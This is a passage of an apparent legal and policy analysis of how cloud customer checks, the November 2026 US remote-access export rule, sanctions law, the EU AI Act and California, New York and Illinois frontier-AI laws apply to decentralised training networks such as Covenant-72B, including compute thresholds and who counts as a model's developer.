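The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade body whose members are mostly small and medium-sized hosting and domain-name companies, asked the department to withdraw the proposal, objecting mainly to its breadth. It argued that a service where users can input information might count as an IaaS product, so the rule could cover blogging platforms and cloud storage. The department had estimated that the rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies. The coalition thought the definition better matched a census category with more than 17,000 companies.

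It also argued that a rule about foreign customers would in practice apply to all customers, because a provider cannot tell who is foreign without checking. This seems right. The draft would require providers to use reasonable diligence with anyone who claims to be American, but it does not specify how much evidence is enough. Since a mistake could cost $250,000 or more, a cautious company would ask every customer for documents.

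The coalition contrasted the department's estimate of 20 minutes and $39 per check with a survey in which banks reported spending $500 to $4,500 on each customer review. The comparison is probably unfair, since a bank reviewing a client's finances has more to do than a cloud company opening a server account. The coalition has better evidence on effectiveness. It cites a 2023 report by the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, which concluded that identity checks like those proposed in Executive Order 13984 were unlikely to reduce abuse by foreign hackers. But that finding is about hackers, who need a server for a short time and can use false identity documents. Somebody training a large model needs many expensive chips for weeks, which gives a provider more reason and more time to look closely.

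The Internet Infrastructure Coalition raised a different objection to the training reports. It said that until the department published its technical conditions, almost any AI model might be covered, because even a model that only generates phone numbers could help a criminal. It added that providers cannot see what their customers are running, so they cannot know when a customer is training a model. It wanted providers to be able to rely on a customer's own statement.

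Heim and colleagues are more optimistic about what providers can see. They agree that a provider normally cannot inspect a customer's code or data, but it knows which chips the customer has, for how long and how they are connected, because it needs this information for billing and maintenance. Their interviews with six commercial providers suggested that companies often collect more detailed measurements. They also cite research in which software distinguished different kinds of AI work with 95% accuracy. However, they warn that the research used clean laboratory data and that a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to the government.

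The two positions are largely compatible, because a provider can tell that a customer is using 60,000 chips and has good reason to ask what they are for, but it can tell very little about a customer using eight.

### Checks on large customers only

Two proposals from researchers avoid much of the problem of breadth by exempting small customers. Egan and Heim, writing before the department published its draft, suggested identity checks only for customers whose total use reached a compute threshold, initially set at about the level needed to train GPT-4. They estimated that training GPT-4 cost around $50 million, so the checks would have applied to only a handful of developers. The government would review the threshold regularly, since better algorithms can reach the same capabilities with less compute. Providers would keep a running total for each customer and begin the checks before the customer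 reached the threshold.

Above the threshold, the checks would be much stricter than the department's. A provider would check company documents and the identities of owners, and would also look into anyone the customer was subletting the machines to. It would report customers who matched a high-risk profile, such as those with unclear funding or strong links to a country of concern. Egan and Heim did not want a general ban on Chinese customers. They argued that renting out chips gives a government more control than selling them, because a provider can cut off a customer at any time, but nobody can recall an exported chip.

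Heim and colleagues propose a broader role for cloud companies, which would secure the models on their machines, keep records, verify what customers say about their training and, where the law provided for it, refuse service. For instance, a provider could require proof that a developer had notified the government before letting a very large training run begin. Heim and colleagues also suggest including American developers, since a dangerous model could just as easily be developed in the United States. They recommend outside scrutiny for the many AI companies that own their data centres or have close ties to the owner, because a provider has little incentive to report on itself.

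The department's proposal would have required a US cloud provider to identify the contributor in Brazil, however few chips they rented, but not an American renting thousands. For a training network, the researchers' schemes would have nearly the opposite effect, because the provider would check the American but not the Brazilian. Neither approach would do much about a training run made up entirely of small American contributors.

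### Runs split across many providers

Both papers acknowledge that a threshold gives developers a reason to split up training to stay below it. A developer could train part of a model with one cloud provider and continue with another, or use several at once.

Heim and colleagues suggest two ways to detect a training run split across cloud providers without the providers sharing information. One is for each provider to monitor the rate at which a customer uses computing power as well as the total. Someone who trains for a week at each of ten clouds has a small total at every one, but the rate during each week is as high as a very large run needs. This does not help with a training network, where the pieces run at the same time and both the rate and the total are small at every provider.

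Their other answer is to set the threshold slightly above the largest existing models. Each new generation has tended to need about ten times the compute of the last, so a developer would have to split the training of the next one among more than ten providers to stay below the threshold at each. Few companies have that much capacity to rent, and using more than ten of them unnoticed would be very hard. This argument is good for a single developer who needs thousands of chips from each provider, but weaker for a network, which can take eight chips from a small hosting company, eight from a university and one from somebody's home. Such a network would still have to find tens of thousands of chips in total, and at present that probably limits it more than any rule does.

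The remaining reply is that providers could share information, for example by comparing records to add up what one customer rents from three clouds. Egan and Heim caution that US antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell each other about their customers, and ask the government to publish guidance. Heim and colleagues suggest a technical system that would let providers compare records without revealing confidential details.

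Both papers mainly address the case of one customer with several accounts, where providers can look for a shared name, owner or source of payment. In the run of twenty, they would find twenty different people who had each honestly given their own name and paid their own bill. Even perfect identity records would not show that the twenty rentals were connected, because the run itself is what connects them.

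To add them up, the providers would need to record information about the run. They could ask customers which run they were joining, or compare the outside addresses that the rented machines contacted. Neither method would require access to code or data, but the second would mean monitoring where customers' traffic goes, which is more intrusive than counting chip-hours. Both would cover only rented machines, because no cloud provider is involved when people use graphics cards in their own homes.

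## Do export controls and sanctions apply when nationality is unknown?

The 2024 cloud proposal never became law, but since November 2026 a binding US rule has required some sellers of AI chips to find out who will use the chips. The rule is an export control, so whether it applies depends on where the chips go and who uses them. Sanctions are a separate body of law and restrict dealings with particular people and countries.

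Whether a seller or host breaks the export rule depends mostly on what they know, while US sanctions law can penalise a payer who didn't know the recipient was sanctioned. Neither the export rule nor sanctions law usually depends on citizenship. The export rule applies based on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so it covers the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company, but not a Canadian company that employs Chinese citizens.

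### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the Department of Commerce, aims to close that route with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It filed the document on 16 November as an interim final rule, which applies before the agency has considered public comments. The rule took effect on 19 November and comments are due by 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

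The central provision is § 744.24, a new section of the export regulations. It requires a licence to export advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, if the exporter knows they are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" of computing power to or for a restricted company. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists about two dozen such countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

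The requirement also covers shipments between foreign countries and transfers within one. If a foreign data centre starts serving a restricted company at this scale after its chips arrive, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer, and the owner or operator needs a licence even though no chip has moved.

BIS interprets the word "for" broadly. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule's preamble extends it to an unrestricted customer who trains models for a restricted company, takes part in such training, or provides models to such a company. This matters for training networks because the person renting a machine is often not the one who launched the run.

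The rule's text does not cover chips inside the United States because nobody has exported them (National Law Review, 2026). A contributor who rents eight chips in Texas therefore does not trigger the rule, wherever they live.

"Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot avoid having it by not asking. To show that it lacks knowledge, a seller should obtain information about the data centre's own customer checks, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls its customers. One red flag is a data centre "declining or being unable to provide information sufficient to verify compliance". In that case, the seller is presumed to know of a prohibited use unless it resolves the problem before shipping. These rules do not require contributors to give a training network their names, but they give hosts a reason to ask for them.

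### How much hardware is 12 million TPP?

The US measures a chip's computing power by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives 15,832 TPP. Aggregate TPP is the combined TPP of all the advanced chips in a group.

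12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100 chips

The National Law Review gives the same figure, and 334 for the newer B200, which it rates at 36,000 TPP. TPP measures speed, so the threshold depends on the size of the cluster, not on how much computation it performs. Under the assumptions used earlier for the Brazilian contributor, 758 H100s would perform about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, between two and three times the training compute of Covenant-72B.

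Lidin and colleagues expected each contributor to Covenant-72B to have at least eight B200s, so the following totals are minimums.

| Hardware in Covenant-72B | Aggregate TPP | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One contributor | 288,000 | 2.4% |
| 20 contributors, the most whose updates one round could include | 5.8 million | 48% |
| 24.4 contributors, the average number submitting work | 7.0 million | 59% |
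| 70 contributors, if all had been active at once | 20.2 million | 168% |

The third row is probably the best estimate of the hardware in use at a given moment. It includes the machines whose work the validator left out, since they were still running. The last row adds up people who took part at different times, which seems wrong for a threshold based on capacity. A run with this hardware would need 42 contributors outside the United States at once to exceed 12 million TPP. Many consumer graphics cards are not on the list of controlled chips, so a network of home computers could be much larger without reaching the threshold.

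### Could independent machines be "linked data centers"?

These totals matter only if the law counts the machines together. The threshold applies to one data centre or to several "linked data centers". Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) quotes wording that describes these as using networking to "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole". The link can be digital, with no dedicated cable between the sites.

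*WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a system that joins two data centres 83 kilometres apart by optical fibre and presents them to customers as one cluster. The definition clearly fits such a system, so a company could not stay below the threshold by renting 400 H100s in each building.

A training network has some of the same features. In Covenant-72B, the regular exchange of updates kept every contributor's copy of the model the same, which could count as sharing a workload and replicating data. But each contributor worked alone between exchanges, and the run creator could not move jobs freely between contributors' machines or stop an owner from leaving. Each contributor did the same amount of work, and the network did not reassign unfinished batches to others. It is hard to call these machines "a unified whole" in the way that a cloud company's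 pooled data centres are.

Pluralis's design, which splits the model between machines, is arguably closer to a single system, although most contributors have consumer cards.

It is also unclear whether eight chips in an office are a "data center". If such offices count and the network links them, each owner would be responsible for a total that only the run creator or a reader of the ledger could estimate. The rule seems to have been written for a company that operates several sites. No authority appears to have decided whether independently owned machines can be linked data centres. This is probably the most important open question for training networks.

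### A company in China launches a run on foreign hosts

Suppose a company headquartered in Shenzhen launches a run like Covenant-72B, with contributors in Europe and Asia. The contributors supply computing power to the company, and those who rent it get it from cloud hosts. The company is clearly restricted, so whether § 744.24 applies depends only on scale.

If one foreign data centre hosts 95 contributors with eight H100s each, it exceeds the threshold on its own. The host may have contracts with 95 unrelated people, but the rule also covers indirect access, and a seller who knows the facts needs a licence to ship more chips to the data centre. If the contributors are spread across 95 separate sites, the threshold applies only if those sites are linked.

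An older control, § 744.23(a)(3), may pose a greater risk to a contributor. It restricts chips exported "for an entity" headquartered in one of these countries. Holland & Knight report that BIS now says the control has always applied when such a company is the main remote user of a data centre, with more than 50% of its computing power. This test apparently has no minimum size. A contributor in Germany who buys eight B200s and uses them only for the Shenzhen company's run would be giving that company 100% of the chips' capacity. If the seller knew of that plan, the sale might need a licence.

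The law firm Morrison Foerster considers the claims about past deployments open to dispute. The Bureau of Industry and Security's text for the older control gives the example of a cloud provider headquartered in China but located elsewhere. Such a company would normally receive the chips itself, so the example offers little support for extending the control to remote users. It is undecided whether the control covers a small contributor.

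### A contributor in China joins a run led from the United States

Here the computing power goes in the opposite direction, from someone in China to a US company. Section 744.24 does not restrict this, so a US run creator does not seem to need a licence under it merely to accept the work.

The contributor's chips may still raise an export-control problem. Katten notes that BIS normally refuses licences for direct sales to restricted countries, apart from a limited route for some less powerful chips bound for China or Macau. A contributor in China with eight B200s may well be using smuggled chips. The export regulations also generally forbid people from using or financing an item they know was exported illegally. A run creator who knew where the chips had come from could be liable, but one who sees only a wallet address and a stream of updates would rarely know, because an update does not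 identify the chip that produced it.

If the contributor instead rents from a data centre in Malaysia, that host supplies computing power to the contributor, who passes it on to the run creator. If the contributor is a restricted company, the host has to count the chips towards the threshold, though eight H100s make up only about 1% of it. It is less clear whether the host has to count them when the contributor is a private individual with no company, since the rule's test concerns a company's headquarters.

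Each contributor to Covenant-72B held the entire model. If a contributor were a Chinese company, BIS might, under its broad reading of "for", treat this as providing a model to a restricted company. All the foreign machines in the run could then be working partly "for" that company, which would be odd because it joined to supply computing power. No authority seems to have ruled on this.

### A run publishes its model for everyone

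Publishing a model raises a similar question on a much larger scale. The hosts and contributors supply computing power to the run creator, who then releases the finished parameters, or weights, on a public website where companies in China can download them. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the rule requires a licence when remote access is used to train or supply models provided to restricted entities. If a public download counts as providing the model, a French developer that trains an open model on 1,000 rented H100s in France could put its host in breach.

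There are good reasons to doubt this reading. "Providing" a model to a company suggests some dealing with that company, and posting a file publicly involves none. A seller would also have to know, when it shipped the chips, that the model would be posted publicly.

The same rule also removes the US control on model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had introduced that control in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, issued in January 2025 and never enforced, for certain advanced closed-weight models, whose developers keep the parameters private. The broad wording remains, and BIS does not appear to have settled whether it indirectly restricts the training of open models, though such a restriction would be strange alongside the abolition of the direct control on closed ones. Whether the machines are linked matters here only if the public release makes the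 training run one "for" a restricted company.

### A host cannot tell whom a run serves

In the last case, a data centre in Norway rents chips to contributors, who use them to supply computing power to a pseudonymous run creator. The host cannot tell whether the run creator is a student in Oslo or a company in Beijing.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that suppliers may need to know about their customers' customers, and that existing contracts may not give them the right to ask. For a training network, this would mean asking contributors which run they had joined and who was behind it, and some contributors would not know.

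The host could still argue that the computing power it rents for unidentified runs is too small to reach the threshold. Suppose it has 2,000 H100s and rents 80 of them for runs it cannot identify. Those 80 chips provide less than 1.3 million TPP, so even if all of them served one restricted company, the data centre would be well below the threshold. A chip seller could reasonably treat that as resolving the red flag. If the host rented 1,000 chips for such runs, the total would be 15.8 million TPP and the argument would fail. It would also fail with 80 chips if BIS treated the data centre as linked to the other machines in the run, because the host would not know how many there were.

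The presumption of knowledge mainly affects hosts that want to buy more chips, because their supplier has to resolve the red flag. A contributor who already owns a server and never buys another may never face a supplier's questions. The rule can therefore put pressure on a growing cloud company while hardly affecting a training run on privately owned machines.

Other parts of the rule don't depend on knowing who a training run is for. Exporting advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand now requires a licence, with an exception for recipients that have a US headquarters or parent. A contributor in São Paulo who wants to buy eight B200s is affected before choosing a network, because the seller has to know where to deliver them.

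### Doubts about legal authority

BIS may not have had the power to make all of this rule. In a 2009 advisory opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, the agency concluded that its regulations did not cover providing computing power as a service. It reasoned that the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user" (quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to cloud access, which Congress has not passed. WilmerHale infers that the agency thought it needed a new statute.

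BIS has a fairly good answer for new shipments. Export controls have long depended partly on what a buyer will do with an item, and § 744.24 attaches its licence requirement to the chip. The answer is weaker for chips already abroad, where the "transfer" may be only a new customer logging in. The rule also gives data centres that already serve restricted companies at this scale 90 days to obtain a licence, but WilmerHale note that it does not specify which prohibition the licence would lift. No court appears to have ruled on any of this by early December 2026, so the rule remains in force.

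### Paying a sanctioned person without knowing it

A run creator who complies with every export rule can still break sanctions law by paying a contributor who is under sanctions. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the US Treasury, keeps a list of people and organisations that US persons may not deal with. The ban also covers unlisted companies that are at least 50% owned by listed people. Other sanctions programmes prohibit most dealings with a whole country, such as North Korea.

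Civil liability is strict, so OFAC can penalise a payer without proving that they knew who they were paying. In 2025 the maximum penalty for each violation under the main sanctions statute was the larger of $377,700 and twice the value of the transaction. A criminal conviction requires a wilful violation. OFAC considers ignorance and honest efforts to comply when it decides on a penalty, but a wallet's anonymity is not in itself a defence. EU sanctions regulations are generally more lenient, because they exempt people who did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that they were breaking the rules.

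OFAC has published some cryptocurrency addresses of listed people since 2018, and a network can easily check its contributors' wallets against them. The check misses a listed person who creates a new wallet. If an investigator later connects that wallet to the person, the rewards already paid to it will turn out to have been violations. Under a 2024 change in the law, the government has ten years to bring a case.

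The clearest case of liability is a US company that pays contributors from its own account. On Bittensor, the blockchain software creates the rewards and credits them according to validators' scores, so no company sends a payment in the ordinary sense. OFAC could still argue that a US validator operator who scores a listed person's work provides that person a service or helps them get paid. The operator could reply that it only measured an update's quality. No court or agency seems to have decided who, if anyone, is the payer in such a system.

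US sanctions usually prohibit receiving services from a listed person as well as sending them money, and computing power is plausibly a service. Sanctions could therefore be an issue even for networks that don't pay contributors, such as Pluralis, which awards only leaderboard points.

OFAC has also penalised companies for failing to use information they already had. In 2020 the wallet company BitGo agreed to pay $98,830 over 183 transactions by users in places under US sanctions, including Iran and Cuba. It had recorded their internet addresses for security purposes but had not used them to check locations. It would be hard to argue that a network had no means of checking if its gatekeeper measures every machine's connection. This criticism applies less to a network that collects no such information, though OFAC may ask why it chose not to.

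### What the Tornado Cash case settled

Some of these systems run on software that no single person operates, which raises the question of whether a government can sanction the software itself. OFAC tried this in August 2022, when it added Tornado Cash to its sanctions list, along with the addresses of the service's smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain. Tornado Cash made payments on the Ethereum blockchain harder to trace. Users deposited cryptocurrency into a common pool and later withdrew it to a new address, using a cryptographic proof that did not reveal which deposit was theirs. OFAC said criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through the service, including money stolen by North Korean hackers.

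Six Tornado Cash users sued the Treasury, and in November 2024 a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, ruled in their favour in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The sanctions statute allows the government to block property in which a foreign person has an interest. The court held that Tornado Cash's immutable smart contracts, meaning those that nobody could change or delete any longer, were not property because no one could own them or exclude others from using them. It also rejected the Treasury's arguments that they were contracts or services. The judges acknowledged that criminals could keep using the software, but said that updating the law was up to Congress.

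The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025, called the removal discretionary, and argued that the case was moot. The following month, a district court nevertheless declared the listing unlawful and barred the Treasury from enforcing it.

The appeals court's decision is binding only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, and it covers only code that nobody controls. It did not decide that developers are immune. In August 2025 a jury convicted Roman Storm, a co-founder of Tornado Cash, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on a charge of conspiring to violate sanctions.

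Most training networks are not much like an immutable contract, because somebody still runs a gatekeeper or a validator, or can change the settings. Even if a network paid its contributors through a program that nobody could alter, the ruling would only stop OFAC from blocking the program as property. A US company could still be liable if money it put into the program paid a listed person.

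## Who must report a run that many strangers carry out?

A company that pays contributors may have to worry about every wallet, but its duties as the developer of an AI model depend on the model and on whoever made it. A regulator can therefore enforce those duties without knowing any contributor's name. The European Union and three US states now have laws of this kind. The EU's lowest threshold already covers the largest model trained by a network, while the state laws' threshold is about 200 times the compute used to train that model.

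### What the EU requires of a provider

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning a model that can competently do a wide range of tasks. A provider is "a natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body" that develops such a model, or has others develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. The definition applies whether or not the provider charges for the model, and wherever the provider is located. Uploading the model to a public website can count as placing it on the market if the supply is part of a commercial activity.

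The Act sets no compute threshold for classifying a model as general-purpose, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an indicative one. A model normally counts if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The guidelines still exclude a model above this threshold if it can only transcribe speech, and they include a model below it if its abilities are unusually broad. They are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission intends to base its enforcement on them.

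A provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An organiser with almost no turnover could therefore be fined up to €15 million.

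If training a model takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that the model is among the most capable and treats it as posing "systemic risk". The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold or learning that the model will reach it. It must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack. The last duty would be difficult for a network whose infrastructure belongs to strangers. A provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

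The Commission expects providers to estimate their compute before training starts, because developers normally allocate their chips in advance. A training network cannot allocate chips it doesn't own, but the Covenant-72B run suggests that it can still make a useful estimate. When participation was lower than planned, Lidin and colleagues paused the gradual reduction in the size of the model's updates so that training could continue until it reached its target number of tokens. They had chosen the model's size and the token target themselves, and those two numbers largely determine the total compute, so low turnout mainly affected how long the run took.

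### Covenant-72B against the thresholds

With 72 billion parameters and about 1.1 trillion tokens, the usual rule of thumb gives:

6 × (72 × 10⁹) × (1.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP

Covenant-72B's training compute is nearly five times the EU's lower threshold, about 1/21 of 10²⁵ and about 1/210 of 10²⁶, where the US state laws begin. A short fine-tuning stage on 14.8 billion tokens adds just over 1%. The European Commission accepts estimates that the provider believes are accurate to within 30%, and an error of that size would not move the model across any of the thresholds.

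It is less clear whether a network has to count the compute behind updates that its validator rejects. Covenant-72B's validator rejected about three in ten submitted updates, and counting them would raise the run's total to about 6.9 × 10²³ FLOP. For the lower threshold, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to changes in the parameters, which seems to exclude rejected updates. For the upper threshold it counts more. In its example, a developer generates 100 samples of training text and uses the best ten, and the compute for all 100 counts. Rejected updates are arguably similar to the ninety unused samples, but the guidelines do not mention them. For a run close to 10²⁵ FLOP, counting them could determine whether the provider has to notify the Commission.

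A developer cannot stay below these thresholds by splitting a run among many hosts, because the thresholds apply to the total compute used to train the model. The Commission also expects a provider that merges or averages separately trained models to add up the compute behind all of them. If the provider publishes the number of parameters and tokens, as the Covenant-72B team did, anyone can check the compute estimate.

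### The exemption for open models

The AI Act waives some of these duties for providers of open models. They do not have to prepare the technical documentation or the information for companies that build on the model, and providers outside the EU do not have to appoint a representative there. To qualify, a provider must release the model under a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, change and share it, and must publish its parameters and information on its design and use. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

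Covenant-72B probably qualifies, because its parameters are public and it has an Apache licence, a common open-source licence. Its provider would still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The summary should be fairly easy to write, because most of the text came from one published collection of web pages. The copyright policy may be harder, because it has to cover how the provider finds and respects copyright owners' objections to AI developers using their work.

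A provider also loses the exemption if it monetises the model. The Commission's examples include charging businesses for a model that is free for academics, and offering it only on a website that charges for access or shows advertisements. Paying contributors in tokens is different, because the payment goes to the people who train the model and does not come from the people who use it. A network that kept the finished parameters divided among its machines and sold access for tokens would not qualify, both because it charged users and because it did not publish the parameters.

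### Three American laws with the same threshold

In September 2025, California enacted SB 53, the first US law on the safety of the most advanced AI models (Goodwin, 2025). It took effect on 1 January 2026. In March 2026, New York's governor signed an amended Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that closely follows California's law (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). Illinois followed in July with SB 315, which closely tracks the definitions and thresholds of the other two laws (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

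All three laws apply to "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". A developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

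| Law | Compute threshold | Revenue test | Position in late 2026 | Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model | 10²³ FLOP, as an indication | None | Applies; fines possible since August 2026 | 4.8 times above |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP, as a presumption | None | Applies; fines possible since August 2026 | 21 times below |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | $500 million for the heavier duties | In force since January 2026 | 210 times below |
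| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | $500 million for the heavier duties | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 210 times below |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ operations | $500 million for the heavier duties | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 210 times below |

Smaller frontier developers mainly have to publish a short report when they release a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that causes a death. California allows 15 days to report an incident, and New York allows 72 hours. California requires the release report to include the developer's website and a way to contact the developer, but not a legal name, so a pseudonymous run creator could apparently comply.

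Sharing an unfinished model with contributors probably would not trigger the release report. In all three states, giving a model to others mainly so that they can develop it does not count as "deploying" it. Publishing the finished parameters for anyone to download would count.

Large frontier developers must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including how they prevent people from taking unreleased parameters without permission. Preventing this would be difficult in a run like Covenant-72B, where every contributor holds the whole model. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also requires large developers to file a statement of ownership. A privately held company must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the past five years. A project owned by pseudonymous token holders might be unable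 to complete the form. Illinois goes further by requiring independent safety audits, and it is the first state to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. In the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that went forward from the state senate, the audits are annual and start in 2028.

The revenue test could let a training network avoid most of this. A run could use more than 10²⁶ operations and produce a free model while its organiser earns almost nothing. New York's original law would have treated such a run differently because it defined large developers by compute. The March amendment replaced that test with the revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. New York's penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million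 for each later one, also apply only to large frontier developers. The organiser of a very large run that earned little revenue would have to report safety incidents, but this provision would not penalise it for failing to.

New York's law covers models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. One contributor's server in Brooklyn might be enough for a model to count as partly developed in New York, though no court appears to have considered this.

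### How soon could a run cross the higher thresholds?

Epoch AI reported that internet-based runs grew twentyfold a year, which amounts to a 600,000-fold increase between 2020 and the end of 2025. If that growth continued and the leading laboratories kept to their slower pace, the networks would catch up in about five and a half years.

They would reach the legal thresholds much sooner, since these do not move with the frontier (though the Commission can adjust the EU's). The time needed is:

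years = log(threshold ÷ current compute) ÷ log(growth per year)

The table starts from Covenant-72B's 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP in March 2026, when the team published its paper.

| Growth per year | 10²⁵ FLOP (EU systemic risk) | 10²⁶ FLOP (US states) |
|---|---|---|
| Twentyfold | 1.0 years: spring 2027 | 1.8 years: late 2027 |
| Fivefold | 1.9 years: early 2028 | 3.3 years: mid-2029 |
| Twofold | 4.4 years: mid-2030 | 7.7 years: late 2033 |

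The growth rate in the first row is probably too high. INTELLECT-1, which Prime Intellect released in November 2024, used 6 × 10²² FLOP. Covenant-72B used eight times as much sixteen months later, growth of only about fivefold a year. Its compute was within the range that Epoch AI had given for the largest runs in December 2025. Twentyfold annual growth from March 2026 would imply a run of about 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by December. Pluralis-13B, the test run of September 2026, used about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly a hundredth of Covenant-72B's compute. Two or three runs are too few to establish a new trend, but they give little reason to expect the old one to continue.

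The main difficulty is finding enough chips. At Covenant-72B's average pace, reaching 10²⁵ FLOP would take about four and a half years. To reach it in the roughly 80 days that Covenant-72B took, a network would need about 510 contributors at a time with eight B200s each, compared with Covenant-72B's average of 24. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP in the same time would take more than 5,000 contributors. Epoch AI put the throughput of Covenant AI's network at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, but at that speed the run would have taken only about six days, so the figure is probably closer to the chips' theoretical maximum than to their actual speed.

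Epoch AI used two older networks to estimate how many machines strangers might supply. Folding@home, which simulated proteins on volunteers' computers, was faster at its peak than the world's 500 largest supercomputers combined. A hundred days at that speed would give about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to cross the EU's higher threshold but not the American one. Bitcoin's network uses about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, well above both thresholds. From this, Epoch AI concluded that training networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold and that the rapid growth could last three to six years. The range is wide because Bitcoin pays its participants, while Folding@home relied on volunteers. Whether a training network crosses 10²⁶ FLOP may therefore depend largely on whether its tokens are worth enough to pay for the chips.

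Larger networks also use their compute less efficiently. Extrapolating from small experiments, Epoch AI calculates that a run spread over 10,000 machines might need six times as much compute as a centralised run to produce an equally good model. At that ratio, a network that used 10²⁶ FLOP would produce a model about as good as one a company could train with 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A compute threshold would then apply to networks at a lower level of capability than to companies, which may seem unfair to the networks but gives regulators a margin of safety.

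### Who is the developer?

The contributors do most of the computing, but they fit the role of developer poorly. A Covenant-72B contributor did not choose the model, name it or decide when to publish it, and so would not meet the part of the EU definition that concerns placing a model on the market. The test in California and New York is whether a person "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to train a frontier model, and no single contributor would come close. The Illinois bill is slightly looser because it covers a person who "trains" a frontier model, without specifying that the person must have used all of that computing power. But requiring thousands of separate reports on the same model would be strange, and nothing suggests that Illinois lawmakers intended it.

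The run creator fits much better, because whoever chooses the model and data and launches the run has "initiated the training", even if other people's machines do the work. AI laboratories also rent much of their computing power, and nobody would argue that this makes the cloud company the developer. A run creator can likewise be said to have "used" computing power that other people supply.

The European Commission comes closest to addressing training networks directly. If different people or organisations develop a model for a "collaborative or consortium" that places it on the market, the coordinator is usually the provider. The collaborative might be the provider instead, and the Commission would decide case by case. A website that only hosts the model's files is not the provider.

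On this reading, the provider of Covenant-72B is most likely Covenant AI, which coordinated the run and whose staff published the model. The company would struggle to claim that the release was unrelated to commercial activity, because the model was trained on a network that pays its participants. No authority appears to have ruled on the question.

A subnet's owner has a different role from the run creator, although one company can do both jobs. An owner who writes the scoring rules and selects the model is probably the developer, but one who only provides a slot on the blockchain for other people's runs is more like a landlord. The foundation or company that maintains the underlying blockchain is further removed, because it supplies a ledger for many unrelated projects. It would normally become a provider only if it commissioned a model and released it under its own name.

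Token holders may have to report a run if they make the decisions about it. Suppose a run starts only after holders have voted on the model, the data and the budget, and the software then publishes the result automatically. No company chose the model. New York defines a "person" to include an association or a "group of persons acting in concert", according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420*, and the Illinois bill has nearly the same definition. SB 53 uses the word without defining it. The EU's phrase "other body" might also cover such a group. There is a good case that the voters are acting in concert, because they make a joint decision. The case is weaker for contributors who compete for rewards and have never communicated with each other, though their machines do work together on one model.

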